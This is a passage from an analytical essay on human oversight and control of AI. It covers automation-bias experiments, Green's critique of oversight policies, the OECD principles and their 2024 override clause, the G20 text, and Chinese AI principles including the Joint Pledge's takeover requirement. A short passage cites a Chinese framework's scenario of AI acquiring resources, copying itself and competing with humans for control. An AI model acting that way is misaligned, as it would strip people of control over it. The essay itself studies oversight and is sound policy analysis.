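All three loop models assume that a person will notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have doubted this since well before the guidelines. *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reports an experiment in which students performed simulated flight tasks, some with a reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Researchers call this excessive trust "automation bias". *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a medical review, lists it alongside the opposite fault of rejecting good advice, inattention caused by too many trivial alerts, and loss of skill after long reliance on AI.

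Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) addresses the legal consequences. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the available evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies nevertheless let an agency cite human oversight when it adopts a faulty or controversial algorithm that it might otherwise have had to justify. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it. Green therefore considers ineffective oversight worse than useless, since it makes bad systems easier to introduce.

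Experiments with doctors provide evidence of the first flaw. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

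These numbers show that radiologists often left a wrong suggestion uncorrected, even though they were looking at the same image as the AI. They do not show how the radiologists would have done on their own, because all of them saw suggestions throughout. The radiologists might still do better with AI than without it, since a system that is usually right could raise the overall score even if nobody ever corrects it.

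*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether training solves the problem. It recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT available. One group was offered advice without errors, and the other was offered advice with errors planted in three of the cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points on each. The study was small and used written cases, but the doctors had the kind of training that ALTAI asks about.

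Professional experience may not help people judge AI advice either. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a warning that, although judges have extensive training in their own field, there is little research on how to improve their judgement of AI advice.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) takes the objection furthest, calling the human at the stop point "a fragile instrument" and arguing that sometimes the safest machine is one that stops itself and only then summons a person. SMIRK's safety cage works roughly like this. When the cage rejects an image, the system asks the driver to take over, but it only examined the image because a collision was less than four seconds away. A driver who has been watching the road can brake in that time, but one who has come to trust the system may not.

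### Designing and testing oversight

Defenders of oversight can accept these findings and reply that they describe badly arranged oversight. The radiologists in the mammography study had no second reader and no warning that the system might be wrong in 12 of 40 cases. An organisation can change both. In the air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues have controllers weigh the AI system's recent reliability, their own confidence and their workload before deciding what to do. They also divide authority, so a tired controller is not the only safeguard. Controllers decide about their own sector, planning controllers coordinate traffic between sectors, and supervisors decide whether the system stays on.

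In the mammography study, the most experienced readers resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Careful staffing therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A hospital that gives the checking to junior staff because the AI makes the work look easy can expect to miss more of the AI's errors.

Some systems make decisions too quickly or in too great a number for any staff to keep up. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) separates oversight from control for this reason, and says that real-time supervisory control is often infeasible. Human oversight of these systems would have to rely on limits set in advance and review afterwards, which is close to what the guidelines mean by "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command".

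The most useful part of the reply is that oversight can be measured. Dratsch and Qazi did it by planting errors and counting how many got through, and an employer could test its own reviewers the same way. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine. The results would help an organisation apply the guidelines' trade-off between oversight and testing. If reviewers catch nine planted errors out of ten, that is a reason to rely on them, but if they catch only two, the developers should test the system almost as thoroughly as if nobody were reviewing it. Organisations would have to repeat the test whenever the system changes. The most advanced AI systems are also getting harder to oversee, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

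*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) compares the conditions for effective oversight with Article 14 of the EU's later AI Act, which also covers automation bias. Checking that such conditions are met cannot replace counting the errors that overseers catch, since the doctors in the 2025 trial had studied AI and were free to ignore its advice.

Green would not reject such tests. He proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then obtain public approval, before it may adopt an algorithm. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the system. The expert group's ALTAI, by contrast, gives a list of recommendations to an organisation that rates its own oversight "completely inadequate".

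## The OECD principles of 2019 and their 2024 revision

On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU expert group presented its guidelines, governments adopted AI principles through the OECD, which now has 38 members, most of them wealthy countries. None of the five principles was about human control, which appeared only as an example of a safeguard. A revision in May 2024 reworded the example and added a clause on overriding harmful systems.

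### What a Recommendation is and who adheres to it

The principles are the first part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Council, the organisation's governing body, can also adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force, but the OECD expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out.

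Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to the principles. By December 2023 eight had done so: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The European Union joined in 2024, which brought the total number of adherents to 47. The OECD still gives that number, and China is not among the adherents.

### Who has to act

The duties in the principles apply to "AI actors", whom the Recommendation defines as "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". These actors include organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. The lifecycle runs from planning and data collection to operation and retirement. The wider category of "stakeholders" also includes people whom AI systems merely affect.

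If a welfare office buys a system that decides which families keep their benefits, the company that built the system, the office and the clerk who operates it are all AI actors under the OECD principles, while a family that loses its benefits is only a stakeholder. The term "AI actors" is more precise than the "humans" of the Asilomar principles because it identifies who owes the duties. But the OECD principles do not divide those duties among the actors. All AI actors should implement the principles "according to their respective roles", which leaves open whether the company must build a way to overrule the system or the office must employ someone to use it.

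Under principle 1.3, on transparency, AI actors should give people harmed by an AI system enough information to challenge the result. The principle does not require anyone to hear the challenge or change the decision. The Recommendation also contains no right to opt out, unlike the EU group's draft.

### "Capacity for human determination"

The five OECD principles of 2019 covered inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Human control came under the second, principle 1.2. Under its first paragraph, AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including freedom, dignity, autonomy and privacy. Under its second, they should implement safeguards to this end, "such as capacity for human determination".

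Human control is therefore a means of protecting other values. It is also optional, because the principle introduces it with "such as", as one example of a safeguard. An AI actor that chose different safeguards would still be following the text. The OECD's explanation of the principle mentions several, including human rights impact assessments, codes of ethical conduct and quality labels.

The same explanation describes human determination as a "human in the loop", but the Recommendation defines neither term. "Determination" is a strong word because to determine something is to settle it. In the welfare office, a clerk would decide each case or at least be able to take any case back from the system. "Capacity" weakens the requirement, since the clerk must be able to decide but need not do so.

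The 2019 definition of an AI system also mentioned humans, describing such a system as working towards "human-defined objectives". This resembles the human-chosen objectives of Asilomar's principle 16, but a definition only determines which systems a text covers. Read literally, it would have excluded systems pursuing objectives that no human had defined, which are the systems people have most reason to want to control. In November 2023 the Council replaced the phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives".

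### What changed in 2024

| Provision | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of principle 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy |
| Human control in 1.2 | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Risks that the safeguards in 1.2 should address | None specified | Includes use outside the intended purpose and misuse, intentional or not |
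| Qualifiers in 1.2 | "appropriate to the context"; "consistent with the state of art" | The same, with "state of the art" |
| Overriding a system, in 1.4 | No provision | Systems that risk "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour" can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" |
| Qualifier on the override mechanisms | None | "as appropriate" |

Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, call the amendments to principle 1.2 substantial and those to the other principles minor. They count the override clause as one of three new provisions. The other two concern misinformation and information integrity.

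The new phrase in principle 1.2 is also the name of the EU group's first requirement, though the OECD did not adopt the three loop models that come with it. "Oversight" is easier to satisfy than "determination". A manager at the welfare office who reviews monthly statistics and can suspend the system oversees it, but does not determine any family's benefits. "Agency" may add something for people who use or depend on the system, if it means what it does in the EU guidelines. Dropping "determination" probably loses little in practice, because the old wording required only a capacity to decide.

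In a report to its Council shortly before the revision, the OECD (2024) justified human agency and oversight by the danger of misuse, such as cyberattacks or disinformation by malicious actors and harm that users cause by mistake. It did not explain why "human determination" should be removed.

The override clause came from a different concern, that humans could lose control over AI systems. The report refers to discussions of this risk, which was a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023. Oddly, the OECD did not mention humans in this clause, although it added human oversight to the clause about people misusing AI.

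### An override without a human

Under the new clause in principle 1.4, mechanisms "should be in place" so that harmful systems can be overridden, repaired or decommissioned. The clause does not specify who does the overriding or who must provide the mechanisms, whereas principle 1.2 expressly assigns its safeguards to AI actors.

The background note printed with the Recommendation describes the clause differently, with the overriding, repairing or decommissioning done "safely by human interaction". But governments did not adopt the note as part of the text, and the OECD warns that such additional material does not necessarily reflect its members' official views.

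A reader could still infer that the clause in principle 1.4 requires a human. The Council stated that the principles are complementary and should be considered as a whole, so the human oversight in principle 1.2 can inform principle 1.4. The concern behind the clause also supports this reading. However, an automatic shutdown would satisfy the literal wording. The welfare office could install a second program that suspends the first whenever the rejection rate doubles, without involving a person.

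For systems as fast as an emergency brake, this arrangement may be better. But a monitoring program can have the same blind spots as the system it monitors. If the aim is to stop people losing control of AI, a person should be able to overrule both programs. The background note probably reflects what the drafters meant, and adding its three words to the clause would have made the meaning clear.

Of the three remedies, overriding a system can correct a single decision while there is still time, whereas repair changes how the system behaves afterwards and decommissioning ends its use. Because the clause joins them with "and/or", a system that engineers could only retire after several weeks would arguably comply, even if nobody could reverse a wrong decision in the meantime. The OECD's web page on the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, does not clarify this. It reproduces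 the new clause, but its rationale still deals with traceability and risk management, which the revision moved to principle 1.5.

### What the qualifiers permit

The phrase "appropriate to the context" lets safeguards vary with the stakes. A service that recommends films hardly needs a human reviewer, while a welfare office does. Any general rule on AI needs some of this flexibility, and the OECD's page on principle 1.4 notes that some risks require a higher standard of prevention than others. But AI actors assess their own context, so the welfare office could conclude that an appeal after payments have stopped is enough protection.

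The phrase "consistent with the state of the art" can raise or lower the standard. A company should not rely on outdated safeguards when better ones exist, but it does not have to do what nobody yet knows how to do. If even a system's developers cannot follow how it reaches its results, the best available oversight may be poor, and the principle then requires little even though oversight matters a great deal.

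The loosest qualifier is "as appropriate" in the override clause. It applies to whether the mechanisms exist at all, so an AI actor might decide that it needs none. The next paragraph of principle 1.4, on the integrity of information, uses the narrower qualifier "where technically feasible", which engineers can check.

The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the 2024 update, defends non-binding principles by arguing that governments can adapt them to national conditions at a manageable pace. The wide membership may well depend on this flexibility, but it also makes it hard to show that anyone has failed to comply. The OECD's 2024 report found progress on all five principles, drawing on a database to which governments report their own policies. For principle 1.2, the report groups its examples under human rights, privacy, quality labels, bias and democratic values, with no group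 for human determination or oversight.

### The due diligence guidance of 2026

In January 2026, two OECD committees approved more detailed guidance for companies. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) is addressed to suppliers of data, computing power and capital; companies that develop or operate AI systems; and companies in any sector that use them. It is voluntary, but the OECD says it has the backing of all member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU.

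The guidance spells out some of the missing practical arrangements. Its examples for developers and operators include monitoring a system with provisions for "appeal and override", having mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance does not fit its intended use, and being transparent about human review of significant decisions.

It further recommends a response plan before deployment. The plan could define:

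- which risks and deviations from expected behaviour should trigger a correction;
- who belongs to the response team, and which decisions each member can make;
- how far decisions are automatic and how far they are left to human operators;
- whether the procedures for correcting a deployment are binding.

For the welfare office, such a plan might name a manager to suspend the system if rejections double within a week, require the vendor to find the fault, and have clerks decide the pending cases. The guidance itself mentions a biased welfare system that leads to thousands of families losing aid. The office would then know who has control, when to use it and how, which it could not learn from the principles.

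The plan could also leave nearly everything to automatic procedures, because the OECD's guidance leaves companies to decide how to divide the work between machines and people. The OECD offers its practical examples as illustrations, not all of which suit every situation. It wants companies' efforts to be proportionate to their size and circumstances, their involvement in the harm and its severity, but it also insists that a company should not shift its responsibility to others. A vendor that sells the welfare office a faulty system therefore could not escape its own responsibility by blaming the clerk who was supposed to catch the errors. One of Green's objections to oversight policies was that they allow this shift of blame.

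### The G20 text and China's assent

China has endorsed part of the OECD text as a member of the G20. On 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, with every member taking part. In the G20 (2019) ministerial statement, they committed to a "human-centered approach to AI", guided by non-binding principles drawn from the Recommendation and attached as an annex. At the Osaka summit later that month, G20 leaders welcomed the principles and again called them non-binding.

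The G20 annex has no separate principle on human control either. It repeats the OECD's 2019 sentence that AI actors should implement "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination", and keeps both qualifiers, but it omits the OECD's definitions, including that of AI actors. The G20 "supports" the Recommendation's five principles but only "takes note of" its recommendations on national policy. In a later statement, which appears in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, G20 digital ministers support both parts, and each member undertakes to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities".

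China thereby accepted, as a political commitment, that those who build and use AI should put safeguards in place, such as a capacity for human determination. Other governments can quote this sentence to Chinese officials as common ground, but China's acceptance is weaker evidence that they all understand it the same way. China also accepted the preceding sentence, which calls for respect for human rights and democratic values, although its government and those of most OECD countries differ widely over what these values require.

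China's assent at Osaka in 2019 does not oblige it to pass a law, require a human reviewer for any particular kind of system, or give anyone the power to stop a system. China has also not made the commitment to the OECD that adherents to the Recommendation make. Its assent predates the 2024 revision, so it does not cover the phrase "human agency and oversight" or the override clause.

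## Three Chinese texts of 2019

Chinese institutions had begun to publish their own AI principles by the time China accepted the G20's sentence on human determination in June 2019. The Beijing AI Principles appeared on 25 May, the AI industry's draft Joint Pledge on 31 May and the Governance Principles on 17 June. All three call for AI systems to be controllable, but only the Joint Pledge adds that humans must be able to take over from a running system.

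### The issuers and the 2017 plan

The agenda came from the AI development plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for the first ethical norms by 2020 and for the first AI laws, along with "AI security assessment and control capabilities", by 2025. It also called for self-discipline among AI companies and for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. Xi Jinping used nearly the same formula at a Politburo study session in October 2018, which CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes. (CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a state think tank.)

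The Governance Principles are the most closely connected to the plan, which created an implementation office in the Ministry of Science and Technology. That office set up the expert committee that wrote the principles. According to the official preface to the Chinese text, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the committee collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted various parties. Zhang (2019) reports in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* that experts expected the principles to guide scientists and lawmakers.

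The Joint Pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Institutions led by four state bodies, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, founded the alliance in October 2017 to help carry out the plan. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 567 named members, 511 of them companies, but state-owned enterprises and government members made up nearly half of the vice-chairs. Luong and Arnold therefore think the alliance's activities probably follow the government's priorities where these differ from the industry's. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the draft calls the alliance "pseudo-official".

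The Beijing AI Principles look the least official. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led their release, together with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). The lead drafter, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was also a member of the expert committee, and Liu (2019) featured him in a report for the state broadcaster CGTN on the Governance Principles. The Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles use much of the same vocabulary about control, but because they share a drafter, the overlap is weak evidence that two separate groups reached the same view.

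The alliance took comments on its draft pledge until 30 June. CAICT's annual white paper on AI, *人工智能白皮书（2022 年）* (2022), listed the pledge among the documents that the alliance had issued in 2019, without calling it a draft. CAICT serves as the alliance's secretariat, so it is likely to know the pledge's status. But the verb in the white paper, 发布, only means "published", and the alliance may have changed the wording after the consultation. The articles discussed below are from the draft.

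The alliance continued this work. In 2020 it issued a guide to trustworthy AI and published its first evaluations, covering 16 commercial systems from 11 companies. In December 2024, companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent signed its safety commitments. These encourage companies to set up risk management teams and test their models rigorously, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). An expanded version in July 2025 added the prevention of risks from the most advanced AI, according to Wang's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025).

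### Autonomy and revocation in the Beijing principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* consist of 15 short principles on developing, using and governing AI. Under the second, developers should "sufficiently" respect human autonomy, privacy, dignity, freedom and rights, but it does not specify what an AI system must let people do. The fourth, "Control Risks", calls for continuous efforts to improve the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of AI systems. It sets no minimum, so a developer whose system is slightly easier to control than last year's has complied.

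The Beijing principles come closest to supervision by an operator when they say that users should have the knowledge and ability to make a system "operate according to its design". If a city's traffic bureau used an AI system to run its traffic lights, for example, the bureau's staff would be the users, and this principle would help if they had misconfigured the system. But if the design itself were at fault, the staff would need to be able to depart from it, and the principle does not give them that power.

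The provision on revocation is more unusual. It calls for reasonable mechanisms for revoking data and services when "unexpected circumstances" occur, so that users' rights and interests are not infringed. Someone who discovers that a navigation app has been selling their location could presumably withdraw the data and leave the service. This resembles the right to withdraw in the EU group's 2018 draft, but that right did not depend on something unexpected happening. Revocation would do little for a driver stuck at a red light, who never signed up for the traffic system and cannot opt out of it while using the road.

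Like the Asilomar list, the Beijing principles address much more capable future AI. They encourage continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". Asilomar's principle 22 requires strict control measures for self-improving systems, whereas the Beijing principles call only for research and for people to consider "strategic designs" that keep AI beneficial. That research might well show that stricter measures are necessary, but the principles do not commit laboratories to wait for the findings.

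### A quality of the system

The fifth of the eight Governance Principles, titled 安全可控, deals with control. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), AI systems should continuously improve their "transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" and gradually become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy.

The grammatical subject of both demands is the AI system, and the principle mentions no human who would control or supervise it. The Chinese is just as impersonal. 可控性 means "the quality of being controllable", and 可监督 means "able to be supervised". The aircraft on Northwest flight 188 had both qualities throughout the flight, including while its pilots were looking at their laptops. Similarly, the traffic bureau could buy a system with excellent logs and a manual mode but have nobody in the control room.

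The next sentence of the principle calls for "AI security assessment and management capabilities" (管控能力), which closely matches the plan's target for 2025. Machines do not assess themselves in this way, so some organisation must have these capabilities, though the principle does not specify which. Because the plan set the target for China as a whole, the principle probably refers to regulators and testing bodies at least as much as to the staff who operate a system.

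The text does mention people elsewhere. Under the first principle, AI development should promote harmony between humans and machines. Individuals have a right to know and a right to choose, but only under the privacy principle, which covers their personal information. An accountability mechanism should make clear the responsibilities of developers, users and beneficiaries. The last principle includes research on the risks of more advanced AI, to ensure that AI always develops in a direction beneficial to humanity (人类, which DigiChina translates as "society"). The expert committee refined and implemented the principles in its Ethical Norms (*新一代人工智能伦理规范*) of 2021.

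Controllability is arguably an engineering matter, because an operator cannot switch a system to manual mode if it was built without one. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, describe the techniques that engineers would need, such as testing a model's outputs, proving mathematically that it stays within its specification, explaining its decisions and tracing how it was built. In their account, engineers continue to check a system after its release. If it breaks an ethical constraint, they improve the model and start a new development cycle.

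That response suits a traffic system that makes one district wait slightly longer than the others. But if the lights are blocking the road to a hospital, someone has to intervene long before the next version is ready.

### Supervision and takeover in the Joint Pledge

Article 5 of the draft Joint Pledge has the same title, 安全可控, and much of the same content, including robustness and resistance to tampering. But it adds that signatories will ensure a system can be "supervised and promptly taken over by humans", to avoid harm from losing control of it.

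The pledge covers more of the practical questions about control than the other Chinese texts of that year. Article 5 provides for humans to supervise individual systems and take them over. It applies throughout a system's lifecycle and requires takeover to be prompt, so humans should step in whenever something goes wrong. The duty falls on the signatories, which are the companies, universities and other organisations that research, design, make, operate or service AI. The pledge does not divide the duty between, say, the vendor of the traffic system and the bureau, or specify which humans should be able to take over.

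If the bureau simply switches the system off, the traffic lights go dark. To take over, it needs a manual mode, a way of noticing the failure, and staff who still know how to run the junctions by hand. The staff's skill is the easiest of these to lose, because people who rarely do a job get worse at it. Article 5 also requires only that humans be able to supervise a system, and doesn't require anyone to do so.

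Article 5 may be too strict for very fast systems. No driver could take over from the emergency brake SMIRK in time, and the pledge, unlike the EU guidelines, does not allow more testing to make up for the lack of human control. Read literally, the article would rule out a brake that could save lives, so signatories would probably read "promptly" as "as soon as practicable".

The pledge has no penalties. Signatories are to accept "society's supervision" and gradually build up supervision within the industry. Article 11 is more promising, because it commits them to make controllability easier to measure and to develop ways of assessing it. The bureau could test takeover, for example, by introducing a fault without warning and timing how long its staff take to regain control of the junctions.

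Under Article 1, AI development should uphold human freedom and dignity and should not weaken or replace "humanity's position". This probably means that humanity as a whole should remain in charge of machines. It cannot mean that AI must never replace workers, because Article 13 promises retraining for people whose jobs it has replaced. A society could lose that position even if every company complied with Article 5, for example if people came to rely on thousands of systems that they could take over in theory but could no longer do without. Article 1 would cover this case but would be hard to enforce, because no single company could tell when its own product had made society too dependent.

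### "Safe and controllable" before AI

In the phrase 安全可控, 安全 means both safety and security, so DigiChina translates it as "secure/safe", while the English version from the CAS Institute of Automation (2019) uses "safety". 可控 means "controllable", without specifying who has control.

In Chinese technology policy, the answer had often been China itself. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) traces the phrase back to at least 2008. It gained importance after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013, when Chinese commentators worried about networks that ran on Cisco, Qualcomm and Microsoft products. Rules for banks' computer systems followed in September 2014. They required:

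- Chinese intellectual property rights in certain hardware and software;
- a "controllable" supply chain;
- encryption that the government had certified;
- suppliers with research and service centres in China, who would deposit their source code with the banking regulator.

The United States questioned the rules at the World Trade Organization, and China suspended them in 2015. The phrase appeared again in draft rules for insurers that October, and in February 2017 "security and controllability" became the basic criteria in draft rules for reviewing technology products. One risk reviewers were to consider was that somebody might illegally control a product or interrupt its operation.

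This control over suppliers has little to do with human oversight. The traffic system could be controllable in the older sense if it runs Chinese code on Chinese chips, even if nobody at the bureau can override it. An American system with a good manual mode could satisfy Article 5 of the Joint Pledge and still fail a review under the older policy.

The older sense also entered writing about AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of an earlier CAICT white paper on AI security calls for "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms, to end a foreign "stranglehold" on them. The 2017 plan uses the phrase more broadly. It calls for AI development as a whole to stay within a secure and controllable range, with attention to employment in the near term and to social ethics in the long term. In this sense, the government would control the technology's effects on society.

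The technical sense seems to dominate in the 2019 principles. The Governance Principles list controllability next to explainability and reliability, don't mention suppliers, and encourage cooperation across borders. Article 5 of the pledge explains the term by referring to takeover. Tencent had also made "controllable" one of its four AI principles in 2018, according to Wu, Huang and Gong. But every official who read these texts knew the political sense too, and New America suggests that the phrase helped the pledge fit wider trends in Chinese digital policy. Chinese leaders still combine the two senses. In a speech covered in Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation*, a senior official named Ding said that AI must remain safe, controllable and under human control, in the context of a drive for technological self-reliance.

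### What counts as loss of control

Takeover under Article 5 is meant to guard against 失控, "loss of control", the opposite of 可控. Writing in Tsinghua CISS's bilingual glossary of AI risks, *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang found no established Chinese definition of 失控 for AI. In ordinary Chinese, he explains, the term covers both a thing ceasing to work according to the rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage it.

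Under Li's proposed definition, control is lost either when an AI system does not operate in line with the goals humans intended or when humans cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. A traffic system that works perfectly is therefore out of control if nobody can interrupt it, and so is one that misbehaves while an engineer stands ready to take over. The first condition is very broad, since almost any malfunction would meet it. The second is close to the concern in Article 5, but the definition dates from 2025, so it is not proof of what the 2019 drafters had in mind.

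Li also borrows two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as fund or equip it, while "effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. By analogy, the traffic bureau might have overall control of its AI system, but it would have effective control of a light change only if someone had ordered that change. The analogy helps separate control of a system from control of a decision. It works less well for takeover, which depends on whether a person could still change what happens, even if they have given no orders.

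Official Chinese texts can use "loss of control" in a more dramatic sense. Li quotes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which does not rule out that AI could suddenly become much more intelligent, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. China Daily reports that this version added a principle on preventing loss of control. The framework also applies the term to knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists could obtain with the help of AI. In that case the authorities have lost control, even though the AI system might be obeying its user perfectly.

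### Tools and liability in the Shanghai guidelines

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, released its *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* on 30 August 2019. The guidelines propose legal responses to the risks of AI. They warn that "black box" algorithms, whose decisions even their developers struggle to explain, will lead to a loss of control over the technology. They propose that laws require developers to design explainable systems, and that companies and governments supervise algorithms, but they do not ask for a person who can take over from a system.

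The guidelines are clearer about who is responsible for the result. They state that "in this age of weak artificial intelligence", AI products are "tools" and cannot be legal persons, and that responsibility lies with their designers, producers, operators and users. Liability depends on fault, and when several parties are at fault, they share liability according to their degree of fault. Hackers are liable for damage they cause by breaking into a system. The guidelines suggest using insurance to spread the cost of harm from dangers that nobody could have predicted when the product was at an early stage.

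If the traffic system causes a collision, the vendor might be liable for a flaw in the software and the bureau for ignoring warnings about it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues would go further for AI agents and assign responsibility regardless of fault. Under the Shanghai approach, the bureau could argue that it did nothing wrong because it had no way to intervene. That defence would depend on whether the bureau should have had a manual mode. The guidelines don't settle this, but a court could treat Article 5 of the Joint Pledge as evidence of what the industry considered reasonable.

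## Chinese texts of 2021, chiefly the Ethical Norms

In 2021 the expert committee that wrote the Governance Principles published a longer text, the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI. The earlier principles treated control mostly as a property of AI systems. The Norms also list what humans must be able to do: make their own decisions, refuse an AI service, stop using it, and suspend the system behind it. Two other Chinese texts that year covered related questions: a standards guideline in January and a position paper on military AI in December.

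### From the January guideline to the Norms

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a voluntary guideline on preventing the ethical risks of AI (TC260-PG-20211A) on 5 January 2021. According to SESEC (2021), a European office that follows Chinese standards, the risks include damage to social values, violations of individual rights, unfairness and unclear responsibility. The guideline sets out basic requirements and then deals separately with research and development, design and manufacture, deployment, and use. This division makes responsibilities clearer than they were in the draft Joint Pledge of 2019, which gave all its signatories one undivided duty. TC260 issued another guideline on the subject in May 2026, which SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) describes as creating no new rules.

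The Ethical Norms followed on 25 September 2021. They carry the name of the expert committee, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, and the official notice mentions that research, drafting and a collection of opinions came first. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a June 2021 report by the German think tank MERICS, counts seven committee members. Two were executives, one at the online retailer JD.com and the other at Megvii, which makes facial recognition systems.

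The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) released the Norms at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who sits on the committee, said the forum would give them the widest publicity. He argued that small problems with a new technology can accumulate until all of society opposes it and development stops. On this view, the Norms protect the AI industry as well as the public by giving companies a clear standard and government departments a guide.

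The Ethical Norms have 25 articles. Article 3 sets six basic requirements for everyone, and Articles 5 to 22 add 18 specific ones for four kinds of activity: managing, developing, supplying and using AI. "Managing" means making plans, policies, laws and standards, allocating resources, and supervising. "Using" includes buying, consuming and operating, so users include both a teenager with a chatbot and a hospital with a diagnostic system.

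### Article 3(4), phrase by phrase

The fourth basic requirement, titled 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness"), deals with human control. Its phrases can be tested on a Chinese court case. In 2019 a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and MERICS reports that he won. The case is older than the Norms, but they cover systems of this kind.

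The Ethical Norms use the phrase **充分自主决策权**, "full power to make one's own decisions", without specifying which decisions. At a park with a face-scanning gate, it could mean that visitors decide whether the park may scan their faces, or that staff decide whom the gate lets in. The noun 权 can mean either a right or a power, so it doesn't settle the question. Read literally, "full" would require a person to approve each entry, which would defeat the purpose of an automatic gate. Other passages in the Norms encourage the use of AI, so the phrase more likely means that people must be able to decide what they hand over to machines, which is close to Asilomar's principle 16.

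The Ethical Norms give people the right to choose whether to accept services that AI provides (有权选择是否接受人工智能提供的服务). Article 19 requires those who use AI to respect other people's right not to use it, so a park that has chosen facial recognition should not force it on its visitors. The Norms are less clear about what a visitor who refuses should be offered instead. Article 3(2) calls for alternatives "as needed", but in a sentence about vulnerable and special groups. A healthy adult who refuses the scan at a park with no ticket window could therefore exercise the right and still be unable to enter.

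The right also covers only "services". A bank customer whose application goes through a scoring model has asked for a loan and may not know that AI is involved. Article 16 partly addresses this problem by requiring suppliers to tell users when a product or service contains AI.

The Ethical Norms give people the right to leave an interaction with AI at any time (有权随时退出与人工智能的交互). Article 16 requires suppliers to offer a simple, easily understood way to choose or leave the "AI mode" (人工智能模式). The term suggests a product that also works without AI, such as a news app that can show stories by date instead of by predicted interest. This requirement is the most practical provision on control in the Norms, because a supplier knows what to build and a user can check whether it is there. It doesn't promise a human alternative, so someone who quits a customer-service chatbot has left the interaction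 even if no employee is available to help.

Leaving also does not change a decision the system has already made. If the gate wrongly identifies a visitor as someone the park has banned, walking away does not correct the record.

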